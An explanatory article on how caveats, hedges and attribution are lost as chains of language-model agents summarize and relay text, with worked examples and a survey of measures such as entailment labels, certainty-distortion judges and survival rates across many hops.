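# Information drift and lost caveats in chains of language models

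## What a message can lose when it is passed on

Information drift is the change that builds up in a message as one language model after another summarizes or rewrites it. Much of this change is harmless, but problems arise when the message loses its caveats. A caveat is anything that limits a claim, such as a "may" or a "suggests", the sample size, the test conditions, or contrary evidence. Without the caveats, the last reader sees a firmer claim than the source supported.

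This has become a practical problem because language models now do a good deal of work for one another. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools to search or open files and continuing from the results. Large tasks often go to several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, divides the task and combines the results, while each subagent does one part and reports back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a working system of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, collects their findings and decides whether to start more. A separate agent then goes through the report and the documents and adds citations.

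A handoff is the passing of a message or result from one agent to the next, which then relies on it. Where each agent sees only what the previous one wrote, the agents form a transmission chain, and each step in it is a hop. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write the chain as

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathbb{T}(s_t \mid \mathcal{C})$$

where $s_t$ is the text at step $t$, $\mathcal{C}$ is a fixed instruction and $\mathbb{T}$ is the model. The next text is a random draw that depends on the current text and the instruction, and on nothing else. If a sample size is absent from $s_2$, no later agent can restore it except by guessing. Real systems are often looser than this, since a later agent may be able to open the original document, but a subagent's report to its orchestrator can come close.

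### Why agents summarize for one another

A model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Windows have a fixed size, and performance drops before they are full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall a window's contents less accurately as the number of tokens in it grows, an effect called context rot. For these reasons, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Compaction is a similar handoff within a single agent. When its window is nearly full during a long job, the agent summarizes the history, drops most of the original and continues from the summary.

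Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup produces more than 2,000 tokens of order history, so a subagent reads it and passes on 50 to 100 tokens with the essentials, such as the order's status and purchase date. That is usually enough, but if the explanation for the fault were elsewhere in the history, such as in an earlier replacement, the support agent would have no sign that it was there.

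Forwarding everything in full would also add to the cost of running several agents. In Anthropic's testing, such systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because they duplicate context and exchange messages. Dividing the work can still improve results. Anthropic reports that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation, though this was a developer testing its own 2025 models. Anthropic generally advises starting with one agent, partly because context is lost at handoffs.

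*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let $G_M$ be the log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of success) when an agent starts a piece of work from a summary, and $G_H$ the log-loss when it starts the same work from the full upstream workspace. If context length did not affect performance, the handoff tax would be $h = G_M - G_H$. Because long contexts do hurt performance, the full definition adds back the agent's gain from the shorter context, so that $h$ measures the damage due to starting from a summary. The definition does not determine the sign of $h$, which the model fixes by assumption.

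Even careful writers can leave out information that later turns out to matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that plays eight lives in a small artificial world, keeping its whole history, with a chain of eight agents that play one life each and inherit only a 300-character note. The chain does worse. The designer of one such world could state its whole rule in 261 characters, so the rule would have fitted in the note. But some rules take several lives to see, and by then the early evidence is gone. Neither a stronger model nor instructions to the note's writer removed the loss. Anyone who summarizes has to decide what matters before knowing what the next reader will need. Caveats are easy to misjudge because their importance often becomes clear only when somebody is about to act.

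### The parts of a statement

A made-up example is the sentence "In one preprint with 40 patients, not yet replicated, drug X may reduce relapse." (A preprint is a paper released before peer review.) A rewrite can keep or drop each of several parts of this sentence separately.

- The **proposition** is that drug X reduces relapse.
- The **hedge** is "may".
- The **scope** is who was in the study and under what conditions, here 40 patients.
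- The **attribution** is the preprint, since that is where the claim comes from.
- The **evidence status** is how well the claim is supported: a single source reports it, and nobody has replicated it.

A single phrase can convey two parts of a message, so cutting it can remove both. "One preprint" gives the attribution and some of the evidence status, and "40 patients" gives the scope and helps a reader judge how far to rely on the result.

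A report can also overstate a finding in some ways while hedging it more in others. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) compare a finding from a paper with a report of it. The paper described, with high certainty, a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The report said that such talk between parents and kids in general "could" cause eating disorders. It widened the scope and turned a correlation into a cause, but the word "could" made it sound less certain. A check that only counted hedging words would rate the report as more cautious than the paper.

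Changes in grammar can remove a claim's scope even when hedges such as "may" are left in place. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looks for three such changes in summaries. A summary may drop the quantifier, so that a result about a certain share of participants becomes "parental warmth is protective". It may move a finding from the past tense to the present, so that a result about the sample reads as a general fact. It may also turn a description into advice, so that a report that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefited from a therapy becomes a statement that doctors should recommend it.

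### Truth, calibration, expressed certainty and faithfulness

It is easy to confuse four questions about a claim: whether it is true, whether the writer's confidence is calibrated (so that about 70% of claims made with 70% confidence turn out to be true), how certain the text sounds, and whether a rewrite keeps the certainty of its source. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration, and use the term "epistemic faithfulness" for preserving the degree of certainty along with the content.

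The drug sentence shows why truth and faithfulness need separate checks, one against the world and one against the preprint. Suppose that drug X does nothing. A subagent that copies the sentence with every caveat has then faithfully relayed a false claim. Now suppose that the drug works, and a report states flatly that it reduces relapse. The report is true but unfaithful, because nothing in the preprint justified that certainty.

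Calibration is a property of a whole set of claims, not of any single sentence. It can also conflict with faithfulness to the source. If researchers hedge a well-established result out of habit, a rewrite without the hedge may fit the total evidence better than the original did. Whether dropping the hedge is a fault depends on the task. When the task is only to summarize, Peters and Chin-Yee count any departure from the source's level of generality as a problem. They take the source as the standard and did not assess whether its conclusions were warranted. By that standard, a faithful summary of an overconfident paper will be overconfident too.

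### Three hops

In the example below, a chain of agents passes along the same constructed sentence. All of the texts are invented, and each agent sees only the line above its own.

| Stage | Text | Lost at this hop | Why the rewrite looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | In one preprint with 40 patients, not yet replicated, drug X may reduce relapse. | | |
| Hop 1: subagent's report | A preprint with 40 patients suggests that drug X may reduce relapse. | The lack of replication | Preprints are usually new work, and the line still sounds cautious |
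| Hop 2: orchestrator's notes | Early research suggests that drug X reduces relapse. | "May", the 40 patients, and the preprint as the single source | The notes give a dozen treatments one line each, and two hedges in one line look redundant |
| Hop 3: writing agent's final report | Drug X reduces relapse. | "Early research suggests", the last hedge and the last trace of evidence status | The report lists treatments with their effects, and "early research" names nothing to cite |

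The last line keeps only the proposition from the first, although a sensible editor might accept each change on its own. Hop 1 even adds a hedging verb. The writing agent at hop 3 is in the worst position because "early research" could mean one small preprint or half a dozen decent trials, and the agent cannot tell which. Cutting the phrase would be defensible if it meant the trials. The agent's output looks settled, and whoever reads it next may build on it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls this effect confidence laundering.

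Keeping the final line short is a weak reason to drop the caveats. "Drug X may reduce relapse (one unreplicated preprint, 40 patients)" uses ten words instead of the report's four.

### Omission, alteration, addition and inflation

The missing mention of the 40 patients is an omission, meaning that the source contained something the rewrite does not. Changing "one preprint" to "early research" is an alteration. If the orchestrator had written that patients tolerate the drug well, that would have been an addition. All three kinds of edit can cause certainty inflation, which is a rise in expressed certainty without new evidence. A writer can inflate a claim by deleting "may", changing "suggests" to "shows", or inserting "clearly".

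Actual cases tend to mix these kinds of loss. In a radiology report cited by Belem and colleagues, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was one possible explanation among others for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease outright. People do this too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found what they call hardened uncertainty. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

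The same researchers audited three commercial AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Two of the three recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, in which no physical examination was possible. These scribes had rewritten the patient's history as examination findings. If a patient mentions a swollen ankle and the note lists it as an examination finding, the claim is the same but its source has changed from the patient to the doctor, and a later reader will treat it as something the doctor observed.

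Additions can also make a message more cautious. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction, and checks them against an external ledger of permissions. In its worked example, the record contains a rejection, but the agent's summary turns it into an approval requirement that is not in the ledger, and the successor inherits that requirement.

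### Why a missing caveat is hard to notice

A checker can look up an invented fact, but a sentence that has lost its caveat is still complete and grammatical, so a reader who has only the final text has no particular reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Even with access to the source, a language model can struggle to detect omissions. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair identical except for one planted error. A second language model, the judge, read the consultation transcript and a note, then assessed the note. The score was how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one, with 0.5 equal to chance. Across eight judge designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers attribute the gap to the question "is anything missing?", which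 they say gives a model nothing to check. The judges used no reasoning effort and gave short answers, under limits typical of deployed products, so the exact scores may not carry over to set-ups with looser limits. Two of the designs showed the same gap when the researchers switched to a model from another family.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Done as a series of separate steps, this caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Done in a single prompt, it caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the errors, including omissions where the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

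An older experiment suggests where the difficulty comes from. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed models the original and the cut version together, and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models averaged 71.2 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false reports. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into the poems and code, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2, and close to 99.5 on the poems. They suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a model's context window to one another, because a gap contains no token to attend to. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised scores by 35.7% on average, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The scores are from 2025 models and are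 now out of date, but Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2026.

A dropped hedge probably falls between these cases. When a message loses "40 patients", every remaining word may still be accurate. Dropping "may" also changes the verb, so a judge with the source can at least compare "reduces" with "may reduce".

Human reviewers may not share the asymmetry. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This evidence is thin, because the task was different and the physicians were not compared directly with the judges. The physicians also missed most of the errors of both kinds.

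## How to measure whether a claim arrived intact

Reviewers miss most dropped caveats, so researchers use automatic measures to count them across thousands of rewrites. Each measure compares a source with its rewrite and returns a number or a label. The drug example is a convenient test because its losses are easy to see. The source reads "In one preprint with 40 patients, not yet replicated, drug X may reduce relapse", and the last agent in the chain wrote "Drug X reduces relapse."

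### Similarity between texts

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, followed unsupported claims through chains of five agents. They define semantic drift as the shortfall from 1:

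$$SD_i = 1-\cos\big(e(C_0),\,e(C_i)\big)$$

Here $C_0$ is the original claim, $C_i$ is the text after agent $i$, and $e$ is the embedding model.

Semantic drift takes little computation to measure, but some common hedges barely affect it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied memory products that turn conversations into stored facts, and tested the embedding model behind one of these stores. Kwon measured how close other versions came to the reference sentence "Alice's clearance is admin", which means that a fictional employee has administrator access.

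| Version of the sentence | Cosine similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Confident, with an attribution added | 0.95 |
| Hedged with "might" or "reportedly" | 0.92 |
| Hedged with "probably" | 0.91 |
| Confident paraphrase | 0.90 |
| Hedged with "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| A different fact (her clearance is "viewer") | 0.86 |
| Recorded "but never verified" | 0.73 |
| Negation ("not an admin") | 0.78 |
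| Unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

The confident paraphrase scores 0.90 and "probably" scores 0.91, so no cut-off could accept the first and reject the second. Even the wrong clearance level, a factual error, scores almost as high as "rumor has it".

The vectors do contain the hedge. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, and it separated hedged from confident versions without error, even for people whose names were absent from its training examples. Cosine similarity reduces the comparison of two vectors to one number, so larger differences can mask a small, consistent one. The probe can detect it because training sets how much weight each number gets. Kwon used a single constructed claim and one embedding model, so other sentences could give quite different values.

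For the drug example, these figures suggest that changing "may reduce" to "reduces" would move the vector very little. Dropping any mention of the preprint, the 40 patients and the lack of replication would probably move it further. But a harmless rewording can move it too, so the score alone does not show which kind of change occurred.

Comparing texts in finer detail doesn't solve this. BERTScore matches two texts token by token using embeddings. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) computed it for clinical documents that three language models had summarized or rewritten. Average scores were between 82% and 86% in every condition, although the models often failed to keep the original level of uncertainty.

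### Atomic claims and entailment

Another approach is to break a text into atomic claims, or single statements, and check them one at a time. Cao and Dou split text at sentence boundaries, semicolons, line breaks and coordinated clauses. Their rules split "The film was released in 2002 and won three awards" into one claim about the release date and one about the awards.

A natural language inference (NLI) model then does the checking. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis.

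The direction of the check determines what it can find. Checking each unit of the rewrite against the source finds additions, while checking each unit of the source against the rewrite finds omissions. A person might split the drug sentence into four units:

- The evidence comes from one preprint.
- The study had 40 patients.
- Nobody has replicated it.
- Drug X may reduce relapse.

"Drug X reduces relapse" supports only the last of these, so checking each source unit against the rewrite finds three omissions. Checking the rewrite against the source examines only one unit. The source doesn't strictly entail that unit, because something that may happen might not, but an NLI model that gave little weight to "may" would pass it.

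Splitting can also cause the loss that the check is supposed to find. If the splitter shortens the source's last unit to "drug X reduces relapse", the final report will match it perfectly. Rules based on punctuation avoid that risk but may not split finely enough. Cao and Dou's rules would probably leave the whole drug sentence as one unit, because it contains no semicolon or coordinated clause.

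### Labels from two-way entailment

To describe how a claim has changed, Cao and Dou compare each agent's output with the original claim in both directions. If the probability that the output contradicts the original is at least 0.65, they label it "contradicted". Otherwise, the label depends on whether the original entails the output and whether the output entails the original. Each counts as entailment if its probability is at least 0.30.

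| Label | Does the output entail the original? | Does the original entail the output? | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | It kept substantially the same meaning |
| Expanded | Yes | No | It survived, with information added |
| Contracted | No | Yes | Only part of it survived |
| Drifted or lost | No | No | The output neither preserves nor contradicts it |

The researchers chose the cut-offs using 145 agent outputs. A language model proposed a label for each output, a human reviewer corrected the labels, and the researchers kept the pair of cut-offs whose results matched the reviewed labels most often. The entailment cut-off is lenient, since an output can count as entailing the original even when the NLI model gives entailment a probability below 50%. They checked for contradiction only from output to original, because accepting either direction had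 produced extra false contradictions.

None of these labels shows whether an output is true. The original claims in this experiment lacked support, so an equivalent output may be false and a contradicting one may be true.

The scheme handles the first hop of the drug chain well. "A preprint with 40 patients suggests that drug X may reduce relapse" follows from the source but omits the lack of replication, so a person carefully applying the rules by hand would label it contracted. The final line, "Drug X reduces relapse", is harder to label. It doesn't entail the source, which mentions a preprint and 40 patients, and on a strict reading the source doesn't entail it either, so it would count as drifted or lost even though the proposition is still there. A more lenient reader would ignore the "may" and choose contracted.

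The label changes again if the source is only "Drug X may reduce relapse". The firm claim entails the tentative one but not vice versa, so the rewrite counts as expanded. The same dropped hedge can therefore get three different labels, none of which specifically records a rise in certainty.

### Additions and provenance

Cao and Dou measure additions separately. Their unsupported detail accretion (UDA) is the share of an output's factual units that have no support:

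$$UDA_i=\frac{\text{unsupported factual units in } C_i}{\max(\text{factual units in } C_i,\ 1)}$$

A unit has support if the original claim or the available evidence entails it with a probability of at least 0.50. The "max" prevents division by zero when an output contains no factual units. If the final report were "Drug X reduces relapse, and patients tolerate it well," the second unit would have no support, so UDA would be 0.5 if the NLI model classes the first unit as entailed and 1 if it doesn't. The rewrite "Drug X may reduce relapse" should score 0 even though it omits the preprint, the sample size and the lack of replication, because UDA measures only what is in the output.

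Some of the chains also carried provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how agents passed it on. In those chains, each agent received a structured record with the claim's support status, source, evidence and transmission history. The provenance preservation rate (PPR) is the share of records that come through a given stage complete:

$$PPR_i=\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of records checked at stage $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of those that are complete.

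A complete record has to pass five checks:

1. The response is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and its claim field contains some text.
2. The support status matches the one the agent received.
3. The source matches the one the agent received.
4. The evidence is still there.
5. The transmission history and the count of transmissions fit the current stage.

None of these checks compares the wording of the claim with the original. An agent could write "Drug X reduces relapse" in the claim field, copy "unreplicated" and "one preprint" into the status and source fields, and pass. A reader who saw only the claim field would still miss both caveats.

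PPR also measures only one stage at a time. If 90% of records pass at each of five stages, the share that passes all five could be from 50% to 90%, depending on whether the same records fail each time.

### Certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues measure expressed certainty directly. Suppose that a function $c(x)$ gives the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source $x_o$ and a model's rewrite $x_M$, the change is

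$$\delta = c(x_M)-c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero. It has an upward part, for rewrites that sound more certain than their source, and a downward part, for those that sound less certain:

$$CD = CD_{\uparrow}+CD_{\downarrow}$$

Counting inflated and deflated claims separately prevents them from cancelling out. If a model inflates 20 claims out of 100 and deflates another 20 by the same amount, the average change is zero, but CD is 40%.

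The difficulty is that nobody has a reliable $c(x)$. The researchers tried existing classifiers that score each text separately, and found that these gave most scientific sentences scores near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. A language model scoring one text at a time was no better, with a median difference of about zero between the versions. The researchers therefore estimate $\delta$ by comparing the two texts directly:

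1. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, sees the source and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, with no indication of which is which.
2. It reasons about the wording that conveys certainty in each text, then says which one presents the main finding more confidently. Its five possible answers range from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, since the position of a text can influence a judge.
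4. If the two answers agree, that answer stands. If they favor the same text with different strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

The result is a score from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

The researchers also tested the approach on pairs with known answers, which they created by asking other models to raise, lower or preserve the certainty of scientific findings. The test used 100 pairs of each kind and an earlier version of the judge that had only three possible answers. The judge recognized 99 of the reductions and 91 of the increases. On the pairs that should have been ties, it reported 9 increases and 4 decreases. A measured CD of around 13% could therefore arise without any real distortion, at least on text like this. Asking the judge to reason first improved its detection of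 real shifts but also produced more false ones.

The judge should easily detect that the final line of the drug chain is firmer than the source. But if the rewrite were "Drug X may reduce relapse", the judge could reasonably return "No Clear Difference", because both versions contain "may", even though the reader could no longer tell how weak the evidence is. The measure also assumes that both texts make the same claim, so comparing certainty would not be the right way to catch a rewrite that changed "relapse" to "death".

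### Validation, and what disagreement implies

To test whether the judge's answers match people's, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 annotators online and kept 129 after quality checks. The annotators compared 240 pairs of texts on the same five-point scale. Each person rated 20 pairs, so each pair received about 11 ratings.

Agreement was low, even though people could take part only if they had chosen the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.25.

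The researchers then compared each person's ratings with the average rating of everyone else, using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47, so on this test the judge predicted the group's opinion better than a typical member did. It also beat the best older classifier by 0.16 on average. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for an annotator, but 0.47 is a moderate correlation, and the people whose ratings were averaged often disagreed with each other.

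Such disagreement affects any measure of expressed certainty, whoever does the judging. A verdict on one pair is weak evidence of how a particular reader would interpret it. An average over hundreds of pairs is more dependable because individual quirks partly cancel out, but biases that most readers share, or that the judge itself has, remain.

The overall rate also depends on where the researchers draw the line. When Belem and colleagues counted only "clearly" different pairs, the range of distortion rates for news-style rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. An older classifier also gave lower rates than the judge. So a single percentage means little unless the reader knows how small a change counts as distortion. Comparisons between models, prompts or directions deserve more trust if they use the same judge and cut-off.

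Some of the disagreement is probably over pairs that express almost the same certainty. In a separate check, three of the researchers labelled 150 of the constructed pairs. On another scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was about 0.74 when the certainty had been deliberately changed and 0.22 when it had not. Readers may well agree that "reduces" is firmer than "may reduce" but differ over whether "suggests" is firmer than "indicates". In cases like the second, there may be no correct answer, however good the judge.

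The human study covered only single sentences. For whole documents, the judge first has to match each claim in the source to its counterpart in the rewrite, and the researchers haven't validated that step against independent human ratings. This is a considerable gap because handoffs between agents are usually longer than a sentence.

### Rates for diagnostic uncertainty

Doubt is easier to measure in clinical text because doctors use a fairly standard set of phrases for it. Du and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents and extracted 9,184 pairs of cues and targets from them. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". Each cue belongs to one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, or not asserted at all (as in "rule out pneumonia", where pneumonia is only something to test for).

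After a model rewrites a document, a program searches the output for each target. If $S$ is the set of all pairs in the source and $S_+$ is the subset whose targets appear in the output, the target retained rate is $|S_+|/|S|$. The other four rates describe what happened to the uncertainty in the pairs in $S_+$.

| Rate | Share of | What it counts | Example, starting from "possible pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
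| Target retained | All source pairs | The output mentions the target | Any mention of pneumonia |
| Uncertainty retained | Retained targets | The level is the same | "may represent pneumonia" |
| Certainty assertion | Retained targets | The cue is gone and the target is a definite statement | "pneumonia" |
| Partial certainty | Retained targets | The level moves toward certainty without reaching it | "probable pneumonia" |
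| Over-hedging | Retained targets | The level moves away from certainty | "unclear whether there is pneumonia" |

These rates describe the drug chain better than a single distortion score. The source's "may" marks the drug's effect as possible. At the second hop, "suggests that drug X reduces relapse" is a partial shift to probable, because the scheme lists "suggests" as a cue for that level. The final report presents the effect as certain. The scheme has no category for the preprint, the 40 patients or the lack of replication.

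The uncertainty retained rate is calculated only over the targets that a summary keeps. If a summary keeps half of the targets and preserves the uncertainty of 40% of those, the rate is 40%, but only 20% of the original pairs have arrived intact. A model could raise its rate by leaving out the diagnoses that are hardest to phrase.

The pooled rate also combines two different skills, keeping a "no" and keeping a "possible". More than a third of the pairs are at the "certainly absent" level, with cues such as "no evidence of", so they test the first skill.

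Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with fixed rules, because a language model that had created the answers might then have graded its own kind of work. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs, with moderate agreement between them, and found 82% correct. The levels overlap somewhat, since the full cue list has "possible" under both the possible and the not-asserted level. Searching for targets can also go wrong when a rewrite for patients uses everyday words, although the program tries to link phrases that refer to the same medical concept.

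The last four rates seem to cover everything that can happen to a retained target, but in each test they add up to only 84–93%. The paper doesn't explain the remainder, so the uncertainty retained rate is safer to use than the exact split among the kinds of distortion.

### A sufficient set of measures

A sufficient set of checks would begin with a list of the source's claims, with each caveat as a separate item attached to its claim. For a sentence about a drug study, the list might include the main claim, the word "may", the sample of 40 patients, the preprint status and the lack of replication. Searching the rewrite for each item finds omissions, and searching the source for each claim and caveat in the rewrite finds additions. For claims that appear in both texts, a judge can then compare the two versions and assess whether certainty went up or down. The judge should also compare some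 pairs with no change in certainty, to measure how often it reports a change when there is none.

Scope needs its own check. The grammatical changes that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for, such as a dropped quantifier, would cover part of this.

Attribution and hedging also need separate scores. Kwon counted both in stored memories. When GPT-4o mini did the rewriting, four of five memories had lost their hedge, but only two had lost their attribution, so neither count would have been a good estimate of the other. If agents also pass on a structured record, the measures should cover both the record and the sentence beside it, because the record can be complete while the sentence overstates the claim.

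Each output in a chain needs to be compared with the original and with the text just before it. The first comparison shows how much information is missing by the time the text reaches the last reader, and the second shows which agent lost it. Reporting how many claims survive every hop also helps, since losses can be heavy over the whole chain even when the average at each stage is good.

Combining all this into one score would require deciding in advance how much each loss matters. Consider three rewrites of the drug sentence:

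- "Drug X may reduce relapse."
- "A preprint reports that drug X reduces relapse."
- "In a study of 40 patients, drug X reduced relapse."

Each version keeps the proposition and one of the caveats from the list, so a simple count gives them the same score, but they would be useful to different readers. An agent that can open documents is best served by the version that mentions the preprint, because it can look up the other caveats. A doctor with no time to look anything up might prefer the version that mentions the 40 patients, and a patient reading a leaflet might most need the one that keeps the word "may".

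## What survives when text is passed on many times

Comparing an agent's output with the original shows how much a message has lost so far, but not whether it will keep losing information until nothing is left or reach a form that later agents mostly leave alone. An attractor is a state that texts from different starting points move toward when models rewrite them repeatedly. For example, if a chain turns both long and short articles into texts of about 80 words, then 80 words is an attractor for length.

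### Chains of people and of ideal learners

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used a method he called serial reproduction. One person read a story and reproduced it from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite later research in this tradition as showing that retelling makes content simpler and more uniform.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed such chains mathematically, using Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and updates it on what the previous learner passes on. Suppose that every learner has the same prior $p(h)$, and that a learner who holds hypothesis $h$ sends message $d$ with probability $p(d\mid h)$. The next learner sees only $d$ and picks a hypothesis $h'$ at random, according to the updated probabilities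 $p(h'\mid d)$. If the hypotheses at one step follow the prior, the probability of $h'$ at the next step is

$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h')$$

which is the prior again. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. As long as any hypothesis can eventually give way to any other, the chain also gets there from any starting point.

For example, suppose that each learner starts by giving an 80% probability to "the drug works", and that one message in ten misreports the sender's view. After ten hops, the latest learner has about an 80% chance of believing that the drug works, whether or not the first learner believed it. By then, the result depends almost entirely on the probability the learners started with.

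Language models may not meet these assumptions. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) defines attractors from the texts alone, partly to avoid assuming that models have priors the way people do.

### A constant chance of loss

The simplest model of a chain gives a detail the same probability $r$ of surviving each hop. If no agent ever restores a lost detail, the probability that it survives $n$ hops is

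$$S(n)=r^n$$

| Chance of surviving one hop | After 2 hops | After 5 hops | After 20 hops | After 100 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

A detail's half-life is the number of hops it takes for its chance of survival to fall to half. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each hop, its half-life is between six and seven hops.

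Keeping several details is harder than keeping one. The drug sentence has four caveats: "may", the 40 patients, the preprint and the lack of replication. If each has a 90% chance of surviving each hop and agents lose them independently, all four survive three hops only 28% of the time.

### A news article after 100 hops

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested real chains on an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three public libraries. They listed 26 details in it, including names, dates, amounts, percentages, quotations, claims and hedges.

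Each agent was a fresh call to Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps. The researchers told each agent that the text came from another AI agent and asked it to share the important parts with the next one, writing only the message. They ran 100 chains of 100 hops each. At the end of each chain, they used one more call to ask the model to share the text with a human reader.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived to hop 100. Two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 hops, and the number then stayed at around nine. A constant per-hop survival rate $r$ doesn't fit these results. A rate that leaves 34% at hop 100 would leave about 21 details at hop 20, instead of the observed nine or so, while a rate that fits hop 20 would leave almost none by hop 100.

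One reason is that some kinds of detail are much more durable than others.

| Kind of detail | Share surviving at hop 100 | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|
| The city's name | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organization, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | More than 100 |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, duration | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims, hedges | Under 25% | 1 |

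When a text contains both fragile and durable details, the fragile ones disappear early and leave the durable ones, so the curve flattens even if each detail's $r$ is constant. The text also shrank from 195 words to about 50, which could protect the remaining details because an agent looking for the important parts of a 50-word message has little left to cut. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

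Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the text stabilizes at about nine details, a plateau they call an attractor. Every chain in this part of their work started from the same article, so other articles might stabilize with many more details or far fewer.

The agents mostly deleted material and seldom replaced it, so the text stayed on topic. Its embedding similarity to the original fell only to about 0.78. The final versions were denser than the article, with about one tracked detail for every six words, compared with one for every seven or eight in the original. Asking the model to write for a human reader raised the average only from 8.7 details to 8.8, because the model no longer had the article.

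These results are thin evidence about hedges, because the list contained only two: "likely to increase", from a councilman's warning about the budget, and "acknowledged concerns", from a sentence about the mayor. An agent can lose a hedge by making a tentative claim firm or by dropping the whole statement. Ghafouri and Ferrara take the rapid loss of hedges as a sign of the first, but the claims on the list disappeared just as fast. The list also had no entry for an unhedged version such as "the budget will increase", so we can't tell from the counts which of the two happened.

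The article contained two other hedges that would have made better tests. The city "expected" to finish the project by September 2026, and the work would create "an estimated" 35 jobs. The researchers tracked the date and the number of jobs but not the hedges.

The article also shows why the assumption of independent losses is doubtful. Six of the 26 details are in the paragraph about the councilman who voted against the plan:

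- his name
- his complaint that the timeline was unrealistic
- the hedge about the budget
- his remark about cost overruns
- the year of an earlier project that went over budget
- the percentage by which it did so

An agent that judges this paragraph unimportant removes all six at once, and with them most of the case against the plan.

### Viewpoints, arguments and emotions

The same researchers gave the chains a text that set out three views on how organizations should manage access to personal data, introduced with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". They counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared. By hop 100, the average number of views present had fallen from three to 0.91. All the original texts acknowledged that every approach involves trade-offs, but only 59% of the final ones did.

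Many of the final texts also presented the opinions as a framework, with "some argue" becoming something closer to "the issue has three pillars". Without the attribution, a reader can no longer tell that the points are positions people hold and dispute.

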